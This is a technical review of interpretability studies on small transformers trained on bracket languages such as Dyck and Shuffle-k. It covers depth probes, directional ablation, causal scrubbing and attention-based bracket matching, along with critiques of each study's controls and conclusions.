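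Bhattamishra and colleagues use a variant of Dyck-1 to show a limitation of the one-layer network. The variant has an extra symbol, 1, that cancels everything before it, so only the brackets after the 1 need to balance. The string "( ( 1 ( )" is therefore valid, while "1 ( ( ( )" leaves two brackets open. Both strings contain three opening brackets, one closing bracket and one reset, and both end in ")", so the one-layer network gives them the same output. With a second layer, the vector at the reset symbol can already contain information about what came before it, and the two-layer networks did well on this language.

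A depth limit causes a different difficulty. In Dyck-(1,2), an opening bracket is illegal at depth 2, so the network must distinguish depth 2 from depth 1 as well as from zero, and it cannot do this from the ratio alone. On strings of the training lengths, up to 100 symbols, networks with only a causal mask got 7.8 per cent of Dyck-(1,2) strings and 16.5 per cent of Dyck-(1,12) strings right. Position encodings raised these scores to 74.6 and 95.8 per cent, but on strings of 102 to 200 symbols the same networks scored 3.1 and 1.5 per cent. The LSTMs scored 100 per cent on both languages in both length ranges.

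So these transformers did much better on a language with unlimited depth than on the same language with a depth limit of two. Yao and colleagues' near-perfect results on depth-limited languages do not conflict with this, because they scored whether the network predicted the right type of closing bracket. A network can do that without tracking exactly when the limit rules out another opening bracket.

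Success on Dyck-1 or Shuffle-k shows that a network can tell zero depth from nonzero depth, but this alone does not establish that it "tracks depth". A probe can test whether the network's vectors also contain the full depth.

### Reading depth with a probe

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained transformers to predict the next symbol in Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. They described each language using one stack per bracket type in place of a counter, so the height of each stack equals the value of the counter it replaces. They then trained probes to read each stack's height from the network's internal vectors after every symbol.

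As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on scrambled depth labels. The accuracy of the real probe minus that of the control is called selectivity. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, credits them with these figures for linear probes:

| Language | Stack | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | first | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | first | 68.7% |
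| Shuffle-4 | first | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | second | 85.8% |

All four selectivity values are well above zero, so the vectors do contain information about depth. Selectivity is the difference between two accuracies, so it also goes up when the control gets worse. A value of 85.8 per cent implies that the control was right at most 14.2 per cent of the time. The rise from 48.8 to 85.8 per cent therefore does not mean that networks with more bracket types represent depth more clearly.

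The control's design also limits what a high value can rule out. In Singh's description, the control probe learns from scrambled labels but is scored against the true depths, so even a probe with enough capacity to memorise every scrambled label would fail the test. The gap therefore shows that the vectors are related to depth, but it doesn't measure how much of the main probe's score comes from the probe's own capacity to learn.

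A more demanding comparison would use an untrained network. Small random weights give nearly equal attention scores, so even before training, the attention output is close to an average of the value vectors in the prefix. Opening and closing brackets have different random value vectors, so a linear probe could recover something close to the depth-to-position ratio from the untrained network. Without this baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the probe's success is due to training.

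Tiwari and colleagues did not claim that their networks use the depth their probes found. Singh set out to test that.

### Removing the depth direction

Singh trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and learned position vectors. The data were 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation. The layer produces a vector h of 64 numbers at each position, and a linear output layer turns h into a separate score for each possible next symbol. A symbol counts as permitted if its score, squeezed into the range 0 to 1, exceeds 0.5. The transformer reached perfect validation accuracy on every language from Shuffle-2 to Shuffle-8 within 25 passes through the data.

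For each bracket type, Singh trained a linear probe that treats every depth as a separate class. The probe's weights form a matrix W with one row per depth. A singular value decomposition of W then gives the direction w, of length one, along which a small step in h changes the probe's scores the most. The intervention is

h′ = h − α(w · h)w, with α between 0 and 1.

Setting α = 1 removes the part of h along w, which is ordinary directional ablation, and setting α = 0.5 halves that part. If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), α = 1 gives (0, 4) and α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 4).

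On Shuffle-6, the share of strings the model predicted correctly at every position fell to nearly zero as α increased. Per-position accuracy fell much less. Removing random directions had no effect on either measure. Singh concludes that the depth representation is "causally necessary for the model's internal computation".

To judge this claim, it helps to follow the altered vector. Singh passes h′ only to the output layer and does not rerun the transformer. Suppose the output layer computes the score for ")" as r · h + b, where r is a learned weight vector and b a constant. After the intervention the score is

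r · h + b − α(w · h)(r · w).

The whole effect comes from the last term, which is zero if w is perpendicular to r and large if the two point in similar directions. The collapse is therefore good evidence that the direction the probe uses to read depth overlaps with the direction the output layer uses to determine whether ")" is legal.

Such a direction had to exist, because a linear output layer that gets every answer right must have a weight vector r that separates vectors with an open round bracket from vectors without one, and deleting the direction of r would leave the score for ")" constant. Singh's contribution is to show that the depth probe finds a direction close enough to r that deleting it does similar damage. But the output layer only has to distinguish zero depth from positive depth, so the result does not establish that it uses the difference between depths 2 and 3.

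The experiment also does not show how the layer computes depth, because the intervention takes place after attention and the feed-forward network have finished. The ablation would give the same result whether the count came from a nearly equally weighted average, as in Bhattamishra and colleagues' networks, or from another combination of the four heads and the learned position vectors. Singh acknowledges that the intervention isolates the output layer, and proposes passing altered vectors through the feed-forward network as future work.

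Singh also infers from the sharp collapse that the network has no second encoding of depth that could compensate for the loss, but this does not follow. The output layer has fixed weights and runs once, so it cannot switch to another copy of the information. If it never learned to use a second copy, h could contain one and the result would be the same.

Intermediate values of α also need careful interpretation, because only α = 1 deletes the depth information along w. With α = 0.5, the vectors still contain all of that information at half its original size, and a newly trained probe could read it perfectly well. Errors at this setting mean that the shrunken values have crossed the output layer's fixed threshold.

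Removing random directions is a weak control. In a space of 64 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/64 of a vector's squared length, so removing it should have little effect on almost any network. A stronger control would remove a direction that is unrelated to depth but along which the vectors vary as much as they do along w.

Whole-string accuracy can exaggerate a network's failure, because a network can score near zero while being right at most positions. If a network is right at 95 per cent of positions and its errors are independent, it gets about 8 per cent of 50-symbol strings entirely right (0.95^50 ≈ 0.077). At 90 per cent per position, the figure is about 0.5 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster, since a bracket that the network has overlooked stays open for several positions, so the network gets more strings entirely right than this calculation predicts.

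A single stuck output would be enough to produce this result. Suppose the intervention only makes the network permit ")" everywhere. The network is still right wherever a round bracket is open, but every balanced string ends with all counters at zero, so it is wrong at the end of every string and its whole-string accuracy is zero. If the network instead forbids ")" everywhere, it fails on every string that contains a round bracket. Per-position accuracy better measures how much of the prediction survives, but it can also hide a complete loss for one bracket type, because in Shuffle-6 that type may have no open bracket at many positions.

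These reservations narrow the claim but don't overturn it. In Singh's network, the output layer relies on a direction that also predicts depth. Sharma and colleagues removed depth from networks trained on nested strings with many bracket types and found no such dependence. In that task, the answer is the type of one particular bracket, not a set of counts.

### Why a count is not yet a stack

Tiwari and colleagues call what they found a stack representation, as does Singh. The name accurately describes the language, since a program with k stacks can process Shuffle-k. But each stack holds only one kind of symbol, so its height is the only information it carries. A stack containing "( ( (" holds the same information as a counter at 3. Recovering the height with a probe is therefore equally consistent with a stack and a counter.

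An ordinary stack also records the order of different symbols, so it distinguishes "( [" from "[ (". In Shuffle-2 the same symbols may follow both prefixes, so training does not reward the network for preserving this difference, and none of the depth probes tests for it.

The word "counter" needs qualifying too, because it describes the quantity these networks compute better than the steps they take. A conventional counter is a stored number that goes up or down by one with each symbol. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' construction, no such number passes from one position to the next. Each position sums the whole prefix afresh, and a closing bracket adds −1 to that sum without removing the earlier +1. The result equals the counter's value divided by the position.

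Dyck-2 separates the two explanations because the order of the open brackets determines which closing bracket is legal. Any network that handles Dyck-2 must have some information about that order, which the two counts don't include.

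## A classifier that decides whether a whole string is balanced

A network that classifies whole strings has to combine information from different positions into one answer. *Causal Scrubbing*, released in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests a detailed explanation of one such network, trained on a single bracket type.

The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and no causal mask. It classifies strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced, using the vector at a start marker in position 0.

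The training set held 100,000 labelled strings. About 92 per cent were random strings of even length, and the researchers raised the share of balanced strings to about 26 per cent. The rest were tricky strings that other models had misclassified and special cases such as strings of odd length. The network was 99.99 per cent accurate on the random strings but performed poorly on the tricky ones. The researchers left the tricky strings out of their tests, so their explanation covers only the network's behaviour on random strings.

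### Two tests for balance

A classifier can check the counter's two conditions for Dyck-1 separately. The total test checks that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the depth test checks that the depth never falls below zero. "(()" has depths 1, 2 and 1, so it passes the depth test but fails the total test. "())(" has depths 1, 0, −1 and 0, so it passes the total test but fails the depth test at the third symbol, a closing bracket with no partner.

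According to the researchers' explanation, the network runs these tests from right to left, probably because it gives its verdict at the left end. In this direction, a closing bracket adds one to the depth and an opening bracket subtracts one. The network also uses proportions instead of depths. Let pᵢ be the share of opening brackets among all the brackets from position i to the end. For "())(" the values are:

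| Position i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Depth from the left | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Depth from the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Share pᵢ | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The depth from the right is negative exactly where pᵢ is above 1/2. A string therefore passes the total test if p₁ = 1/2 and the depth test if no pᵢ exceeds 1/2. The string "())(" fails the depth test at position 4.

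The reading direction can change which tests an unbalanced string fails, but not the verdict. From the right, the depths of "(()" are 1, 0 and −1, so it fails both tests.

### The proposed circuit

In this explanation, four of the six attention heads and the feed-forward networks of the first two layers each have a role. The original labels for layers and heads start at zero.

| Component | Layer | Original label | Proposed job |
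|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging head | first | 0.0 | Compute pᵢ at every position |
| Feed-forward networks | first and second | none | Turn each pᵢ into a pass or a fail |
| Total heads | second and third | 1.0 and 2.0 | Carry the result of the total test from position 1 to the start marker |
| Depth head | third | 2.1 | Bring any failure of the depth test to the start marker |

The averaging head attends about equally to its own position and all later ones, a mirror image of the uniform attention in the hand-written solution. Each opening bracket contributes a vector u to the average and each closing bracket a vector v. The two point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995, where −1 would be a perfect opposite. If v = −u, the head's output at position i is

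pᵢu + (1 − pᵢ)v = (2pᵢ − 1)u.

For "())(", the factor 2pᵢ − 1 is 0, −1/3, 0 and 1 at the four positions. It is positive only at position 4, where the string fails the depth test.

The researchers derived this formula only for positions that hold an opening bracket, because the head's attention there does not depend on which brackets it reads. The formula still covers the position where the depth first drops below zero, because only an opening bracket lowers the depth when the string is read from the right.

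The feed-forward networks must then turn the factor into a yes or a no. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero could flag position 4, since it would respond only to a positive factor. The total test must respond to both signs, because a string with too many or too few opening brackets fails. It also needs a sharp threshold, because the factor at position 1 is only 1/20 in a string with 21 opening and 19 closing brackets. The researchers did not trace the individual neurons, so how the feed-forward networks do this remains open.

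At the start marker, the depth head concentrates its attention on positions that failed and writes evidence that the string is unbalanced. For "())(", the total heads compute p₁ = 1/2 and write evidence that the string is balanced, so the depth head's evidence has to outweigh theirs for the classifier to be correct.

The total heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one. This check is redundant because any string that begins with a closing bracket already fails one of the two tests.

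Before testing the whole explanation, the researchers measured how much two third-layer heads, the total head and the depth head, each shifted the classifier's output. Both heads behaved as expected on balanced strings and on strings that failed only the total test. But on about half of the strings that failed only the depth test, the total head also shifted the output towards "unbalanced", which its proposed role does not explain. The depth head missed some strings that failed both tests.

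### How causal scrubbing works

Activation patching usually copies one chosen vector from one run into another. Causal scrubbing tests a complete explanation by making, all at once, every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right.

The researcher first describes the network as a graph, in which each node is a computation, such as the output of one head, and arrows show which computations feed into which. A second, smaller graph expresses the hypothesis. Its nodes compute simple properties of the string, such as whether the totals are equal, and each corresponds to one node of the network. This permits two kinds of replacement:

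- If a node of the network corresponds to a property, its output may come from any other string with the same value of that property.
- If a node corresponds to nothing in the hypothesis, its output may come from any string at all.

Suppose the hypothesis is only that the total heads perform the total test and the depth head performs the depth test. The procedure picks a reference string, such as "(())", which is balanced. For each total head, it picks a random string with equal totals, such as "()()" or ")()(", and uses that head's output on it. For the depth head, it does the same with a string that passes the depth test from the right, such as "()))". All other inputs to the final step come from one unrestricted random string. The network combines these pieces into a verdict, and the procedure compares it with the label of the reference string, which the network never processes.

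A more detailed hypothesis allows further replacements inside each branch. If a total head depends only on the averaging head's output at position 1 and on the type of the first bracket, these two inputs can come from different strings. The string that supplies the averaging head's output must agree with the reference on the result of the total heads' check, while the string that supplies the bracket type must agree only on the first bracket. In the most detailed version, one verdict combines pieces from up to 51 strings.

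Redwood Research took the replacements from real strings to test whether a component carries relevant information. Setting the component's output to zero or to its average tests instead what happens when the output stops varying. A vector from another string has all the usual properties of that component's output except its connection to the correct answer.

### The scores

The researchers ran each version of the hypothesis on 2,000 sets of replacements and measured the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The untouched network has a loss of 0.0003. Pairing its verdicts with randomly shuffled labels gives 4.30. The recovered share places the scrubbed network's loss L between these two:

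recovered share = 1 − (L − 0.0003) / 4.30.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total heads do the total test, depth head does the depth test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but total heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adding where the total heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Same, with the averaging head's output reduced to one direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
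| Adding that the depth head checks each position separately | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Same, with a corrected share in place of pᵢ | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Full circuit, with one direction and the corrected share | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Including the check on the first bracket raised the score from 88 to 93 per cent. Without the check, a total head's output on a balanced reference string could be replaced by its output on ")()(", which has as many opening as closing brackets but is treated by the head as unbalanced. The check rules out that replacement, and the loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

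The next two versions add to the 93 per cent hypothesis that the total heads read the averaging head's output at position 1, and that only the part of this output that follows the formula matters. The score drops to 88 per cent. As a control, the researchers replaced the averaging head's output in these branches with its output on a random string, and the score was still 84 per cent. The head therefore matters here, but the proposed account scores only four percentage points higher than one in which the total heads get no information from it.

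The depth head was harder to explain. In this version of the hypothesis, its input at each position may come from a different string, as long as that string gives the same depth-test result there. A single false alarm can make the head reject a balanced string. If each replaced vector had a 2 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, 40 of them would cause at least one 55 per cent of the time. The scrubbed network did reject too many strings, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced ones, and the recovered share fell to 77 per cent.

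A closer look at the averaging head raised this to 84 per cent. The head also pays some attention to earlier positions, so the researchers replaced pᵢ with

b × (share of opening brackets before i) + (1 − b) × pᵢ,

where b is the fraction of attention that goes to earlier positions. They estimated b for each position and string length. At position 1 nothing comes earlier, so b is zero and the total test is unchanged.

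The leak causes no errors when the totals are equal. If more than half of the brackets from i onwards are then opening ones, fewer than half of those before i are. Each later position still gets more attention than each earlier one, so the corrected share stays above 1/2. When the totals are unequal, the depth test can miss a failure. For example, in a string of seven closing brackets followed by one opening bracket, pᵢ is 1 at the last position, but with b = 0.6 the corrected share is only 0.4. The total heads still detect this failure. The leak therefore explains why the depth head missed some strings that failed both tests.

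### What the missing share means

The full circuit recovers 72 per cent of the loss. Redwood Research attributes the remaining 28 per cent to missing routes for information and slightly wrong descriptions of what the components compute. The 28 per cent doesn't measure how much of the mechanism is unknown or how many strings the scrubbed network gets wrong.

One missing route may run through the second layer's other head, which has no role in the explanation. The researchers found early signs that this head detects some depth failures and passes this information to position 1, where the third-layer total head reads it. That would explain why the total head unexpectedly reacts to strings that fail only the depth test.

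The scale makes the scores look better than they are. A predictor that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26 per cent has a loss of about 0.57, which corresponds to a recovered share of 87 per cent. The full circuit does worse than this constant guess, and the versions at 88 per cent do barely better. One of the researchers pointed out the problem after publication and agreed that the original comparison should have included a constant guess.

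His defence was that the scrubbed network is still very confident, so each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss, and that rescaling its confidence should bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. He did not report trying this, but the accuracy figures support him. Always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 per cent of the time, while the scrubbed full circuit is right 82 per cent of the time, so some of the relevant information clearly survives the replacements. The broad division of labour between the total heads and the depth head has much better support, because its loss of 0.30 is about half that of the constant guess.

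A hypothesis can also score highly while explaining little. The hypothesis that the network's output depends on whether the string is balanced recovers 100 per cent, because it allows only swaps between strings with the same label, but it leaves the mechanism unexplained. A score is therefore informative only when considered together with how specific the hypothesis is. Even the first version in the table scored 88 per cent without including the check on the first bracket, because on random strings the total test usually gives the same result as the more complete check.

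### Wrong hypotheses with good scores

Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small hand-made programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they scored all 24 possible hypotheses about that order. The correct hypothesis had zero loss, and the loss grew as more of the order was wrong.

The method can also accept a false hypothesis when errors cancel. In one example, the task is to add a list of numbers whose last entry is either +1 or −1. The program adds them correctly but then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last entry, so the method can replace that entry with the last entry of another list. Half the time the entry stays the same and the error remains 2. A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter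 −1 becomes +1 and the error rises to 4. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 per cent.

This kind of cancellation can happen only when a program makes mistakes that the replacements correct. The bracket network makes almost none on random strings, so replacements can barely lower its average loss, and any harm they do shows up in the score.

A related effect appeared in the bracket experiments. The researchers' hypothesis about the depth head had scored 77 per cent. They made it more specific by splitting the head's input at each position into parts and taking the parts from different strings. The score rose to 84 per cent, although a more specific hypothesis should do no better, because mixing several strings had diluted the stray false alarms. The researchers rejected the improvement because the more specific hypothesis also allows all the parts to come from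 the same string, which brings the score back to 77 per cent.

This points to a general remedy, which one of the method's developers proposed in reply to Scheurer and colleagues. An adversary chooses whichever permitted set of replacements makes the hypothesis look worst, instead of making as many replacements as possible. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that this would catch their main examples, but warned that a worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. The method's developers also had no general way to combine an adversary's hypothesis with the original when the two graphs have incompatible shapes.

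Another proposal was to compare the scrubbed network's outputs with the original's on each string, so that gains and losses cannot offset each other. Defenders of the average loss replied that part of a network's behaviour is random interference, which an explanation of why the network performs well need not reproduce. The critic answered that a component with no net effect on one set of strings may determine the outcome on another. On this view, the average loss is a reasonable way to test an explanation of why the bracket network succeeds on random strings, but a poor guide to how the network would handle the tricky strings that the tests left out.

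Causal scrubbing also doesn't test how a node computes its result. Scheurer and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y. For positive numbers, this is equivalent to checking whether x is greater than y, so a hypothesis with a single node for that comparison gets a perfect score. Similarly, a node for "equal totals" could work by averaging, using an ordinary counter, or cancelling pairs. The remedy is to split the node into steps, as the researchers did when they traced the test for equal totals back to the averaging head.

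Some readers felt that the method is too strict about which explanations count as correct. One of its authors replied that a hypothesis implies that every permitted replacement is harmless, so a failed test is evidence against the hypothesis. Another researcher reported that a published explanation of a small network for modular arithmetic held up quite well under the same kind of test, so the standard is at least not impossible to meet.

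A middling score is harder to interpret. A few months after *Causal Scrubbing* was published, its co-author Buck Shlegeris admitted, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". He proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that fool the network. He later wrote that the method's negative results had led the team to give up interpretability research.

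## Finding the matching bracket when there are many types

A network that classifies strings of round brackets can use totals and proportions, but one that predicts the next symbol in a language with twenty bracket types needs the type of the last unclosed bracket, which may be dozens of positions back. The second attention layer of the hand-written solution attends directly to that bracket, and researchers have found trained networks whose attention does the same.

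### The start marker

The idea that training produces this lookup goes back to *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, in which Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang trained two-layer transformers, with four heads per layer, on Dyck-1 to Dyck-4. The networks had a causal mask but no position vectors. The researchers tested one version with a start marker before the string and one without. As in the counting experiments, a network got a string right only if it predicted the full set of permitted symbols at every position. The training strings had 2 to 50 symbols. The table gives the percentage of longer strings each network got right, with LSTMs for comparison.

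| Language | Length | Transformer with marker | Transformer without marker | LSTM with marker | LSTM without marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 76–100 | 93.3 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 88.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 102–126 | 58.8 | under 0.1 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Dyck-4 | 76–100 | 93.8 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| Dyck-4 | 102–126 | 72.4 | 9.1 | 55.9 | 60.2 |

The start marker helped the transformers a lot but slightly hurt the LSTMs. The transformers benefited because attention in their first layer was almost uniform with or without the marker, and a uniform average carries information about position only if it includes a start marker, as in Hayakawa and Sato's construction. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the vectors entering the second layer for "( ( ) )" and found that those for the opening brackets were nearly identical without the marker but distinguishable with it.

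In the version with the marker, one second-layer head had stack-like attention. When no bracket was open, this head attended to the marker, which represented an empty stack.

To measure this, the researchers called a network's attention compatible with a stack if, at every closing bracket that leaves another bracket open, at least one head gave its largest weight to the last open bracket. The network with the marker met this criterion on all strings of the training lengths. Between lengths 50 and 100, its compatibility and accuracy correlated at about 0.9 or more, but both fall as strings get longer, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The measure also doesn't require concentrated attention, since a head with 30 per cent of its weight on the right bracket meets the criterion if every other position gets less.

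The network without the marker is harder to fit into this account, because it predicted brackets almost perfectly on Dyck-2 strings of 40 to 50 symbols even though no head consistently pointed to the right ones (its compatibility was almost zero). On Dyck-1, even the network with the marker had no stack-like head, because counting is enough there. The study compared attention patterns with accuracy but did not alter the attention, so it could not establish that the stack-like head produced the correct predictions.

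### Cutting the link to the last open bracket

Sharma and colleagues ran that test in 2026 on simpler networks, with two layers and one attention head in each. The networks used vectors with 16, 32 or 64 components and had between 15,424 and 135,424 parameters. After training on Dyck-(20,10), they got 98.2 to 100 per cent of distant pairs right. The second layer put between about 0.98 and 0.997 of its attention on the last open bracket. Because that layer had only one head, no other head in it could have been matching the brackets.

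The same pattern appeared in four harder variants, where equal attention to all positions would have given the last open bracket a weight of only 0.013 to 0.017. The researchers then blocked the link from the predicting position to the last open bracket. Accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 for a randomly chosen link. Subtracting each variant's loss from its original accuracy shows how little remained:

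| Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after the cut | Guessing one of k types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The networks' accuracy fell to about the level of guessing the bracket type at random. This is much more informative than a large drop alone, because accuracy would have stayed above chance if the networks had even a partial second source of information about the type.

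When the researchers block a link that had 98 per cent of the attention weight, the softmax scales the remaining 2 per cent up to 100 per cent. The network then receives a strong signal from the wrong brackets, which could overwhelm a weak backup mechanism.

The random link is a weak control because the links it is drawn from together receive only about 2 per cent of the attention, so removing one barely changes the head's output. The comparison rules out damage from the blocking procedure itself, but any head with such concentrated attention would pass it.

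### Where the bracket type arrives

The patching experiment, in which Sharma and colleagues changed the type of one opening bracket, helps with the question of a backup. They kept only the cases where this change made the network predict the wrong closing bracket, and they restored vectors at five points: after the embedding, and after the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer. They measured the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect closing brackets, which can show a partial recovery even when the prediction stays wrong.

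The architecture guarantees full recovery after the second layer's attention, so only the three earlier points provide evidence. At those points, restoring the vector at the predicting position closed essentially none of the gap. It should have closed at least part of the gap if the first layer had already delivered the distant bracket's type to that position. Together with the result of blocking the link, this is strong evidence that the type travels through one connection in the second layer.

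Neither experiment shows how the head selects that connection. The depth probe gave the same readings for the original and altered strings, so the patch could not test whether the head uses depth to find the matching bracket.

### Reading depth and distance

The researchers trained linear probes for depth on the output of the second layer. They also trained a probe for distance, the number of steps between two brackets along the branches of the string's parse tree. This probe learns a linear map under which the ordinary distance between two transformed vectors should match the distance in the tree.

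Each probe was tested on strings similar to its training data and on two shifted sets. For the first set, the probe was trained on strings of at most 64 symbols and tested on strings of at least 128. For the second, it was trained on strings nested at most 4 deep and tested on strings that reached a depth of 8 or more. These limits applied to the probe's training data, so a failure here means that the probe transfers poorly, and the network may still handle the longer or deeper strings well.

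| Quantity | Test strings | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | similar | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Depth | longer | 0.18 | −2.20 |
| Depth | deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 |
| Distance | similar | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| Distance | longer | 0.18 | −1.98 |
| Distance | deeper | 0.19 | −1.18 |

R² is the share of the variance that a probe accounts for, and a negative value means that always guessing the average would do better. The researchers prefer the correlation because the average depth rises from about 1 to about 5 on the deeper strings, and missing that shift lowers a probe's R². This is reasonable for depth, but the distance probe has a negative R² even on similar strings, so it is generous to call distance "decodable" in these networks. A probe for the type of the last open bracket was right every time on all three sets.

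Depth was easier to read in the harder variants, though less so with 40 bracket types than with 20.

### Removing what the probes found

Removing the depth direction from the second layer's output had almost no effect on distant pairs. Removing distance directions also had little effect when only a few were removed. The table compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random directions out of 64.

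| Directions removed | Loss, distance directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Deleting random directions did more harm than deleting the probe's directions at every size. This is probably because a bracket's type does not affect its place in the tree, so the directions that encode type are of little use to a distance probe. Deleting the probe's directions would then leave intact the type information that the output layer uses, while deleting random directions would remove some of it. At 16 directions, the spread of results for the distance probe (0.447) exceeded the average loss, so the damage varied widely between measurements.

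Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are decodable but have little causal role in the residual stream. Their third probe, which reads the type of the last open bracket, gives a reason for caution. Removing the direction this probe used did far less damage than cutting the attention link, and they infer that the network uses the type in the attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the output layer computes its scores only from the second layer's output, so a network that predicts the right type must use the type information in that vector. The test therefore gave a small effect for information that the network uses. Twenty types can occupy up to nineteen independent directions, so deleting one direction may leave nearly all the types distinguishable.

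*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the problem is general. Its experiments included four-layer transformers trained to output the nesting depth of Dyck-2 strings, up to a depth of 10. A probe on the first layer's output read the depth perfectly. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a new probe trained on the altered vectors also read the depth perfectly. The same happened after Jiang removed every direction the original probe used.

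Suppose a network stores the same value y twice, as the vector (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y exactly. The network's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. Since y is still available in both cases, we can't tell from the accuracy whether the network needs it.

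The near-zero result for the bracket networks therefore shows only that the output layer doesn't depend on the particular depth direction the probe found. A broader claim would first require checking that a newly trained probe can no longer read depth from the altered vectors.

### Does depth guide the search?

Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that the directions found by a probe play a role in the second layer's attention. They mapped these directions into the spaces of the layer's queries and keys, removed them there, and recomputed the attention. The weight on the last open bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Since that weight had been close to one, the head lost most of its attention to that bracket.

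Removing the directions from the queries alone or from the keys alone also caused a large drop. Keeping only these directions disrupted the attention too, so the search depends on them but also on other information. Taken at face value, these results contradict any general claim that the network does not use depth or distance. They fit the hand-written solution, which no longer uses depth once the second layer has found the bracket.

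The drop seems too large to come only from losing track of depth, though. In Yao and colleagues' construction, a head whose score had lost its depth term would choose the most recent opening bracket. After "( [ ] { [ ]", it would pick the "[" at position 5, which is already closed, instead of the "{" at position 4. But directly after any opening bracket, the most recent opening bracket is also the last unclosed one, and half the symbols in a balanced string are opening brackets. If the reported average covers all positions, a head that had lost only the depth term should still put about half its attention on the last unclosed bracket, but the trained head put only between a tenth and a fifth there.

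The removal probably damaged more than depth information. Removing 32 dimensions deletes a large part of the query and key spaces, and the useful comparison would be removing random directions from the same spaces. The probes also learned from the second layer's output vectors, while the queries and keys come from its input vectors. The experiment makes it likely that depth or distance information helps steer the attention, but it can't separate their effects or show how much each contributes.

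A more direct test would be to find the depth directions in the first layer's output, remove them, and measure how the attention changes. If the network works like the construction, the attention should shift to the most recent opening bracket, and the network should make the corresponding errors.

Jiang found that all four first-layer heads of the Dyck-2 transformer spread their attention almost evenly over the prefix, with a slight preference for recent symbols, and that the feed-forward network then extracted the depth. First-layer attention was also nearly uniform in the 2020 networks. Both results match the construction's first step, though Jiang's network had to compute depth because depth was its required output.

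### When depth is the answer

Removing depth had only a weak effect here, whereas in Singh's work on interleaved brackets, removing a depth direction reduced whole-string accuracy to nearly zero. The two results are compatible because the networks had to predict different things and the researchers intervened in different places.

| Study | What the network predicts | Vector altered | Effect of removing depth directions |
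|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | The set of legal symbols in Shuffle-6 | Output of the only layer | Almost no strings entirely right |
| Sharma and colleagues | The next symbol, scored on the type of distant closing brackets | Output of the second layer | Almost none on distant pairs |
| Jiang | The depth in Dyck-2 | Output of the first of four layers | 83% of above-chance accuracy lost with 32 directions |

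Singh's intervention and that of Sharma and colleagues both came just before the output layer. In Shuffle-6, the counts decide which closing brackets are legal, and the output layer reads them directly from the vector Singh altered, so the intervention removed part of the answer. In Dyck-(20,10), depth can at most help to find a bracket, and the second layer had already retrieved that bracket's type when Sharma and colleagues removed depth, so the network had probably finished using depth by then.

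In Dyck-(20,10), depth also matters because no bracket can close at depth 0 and none can open at depth 10. Training rewards the network for getting these cases right, so its output layer may well use depth for them. Accuracy on distant pairs would not show whether the ablation hurt these predictions, because it measures only whether the network picks the right type of closing bracket. Scoring the same ablation at depths 0 and 10 would be a fairer test of whether the output layer ignores depth.

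Jiang's figure comes from a more thorough method, which trains a probe, removes its direction, and repeats the process on what is left. After 32 rounds, the Dyck-2 transformer had lost 83 per cent of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 4 per cent after removing 32 random directions. This is good evidence that depth matters in a network trained to report it, as expected. Erasing depth completely with this method is harder. After 100 of the 128 directions were removed, a new probe still identified the depth 31 per cent of the time, against about 9 per cent by chance, and removing 100 random directions was enough to reduce above-chance accuracy by 59 per cent.

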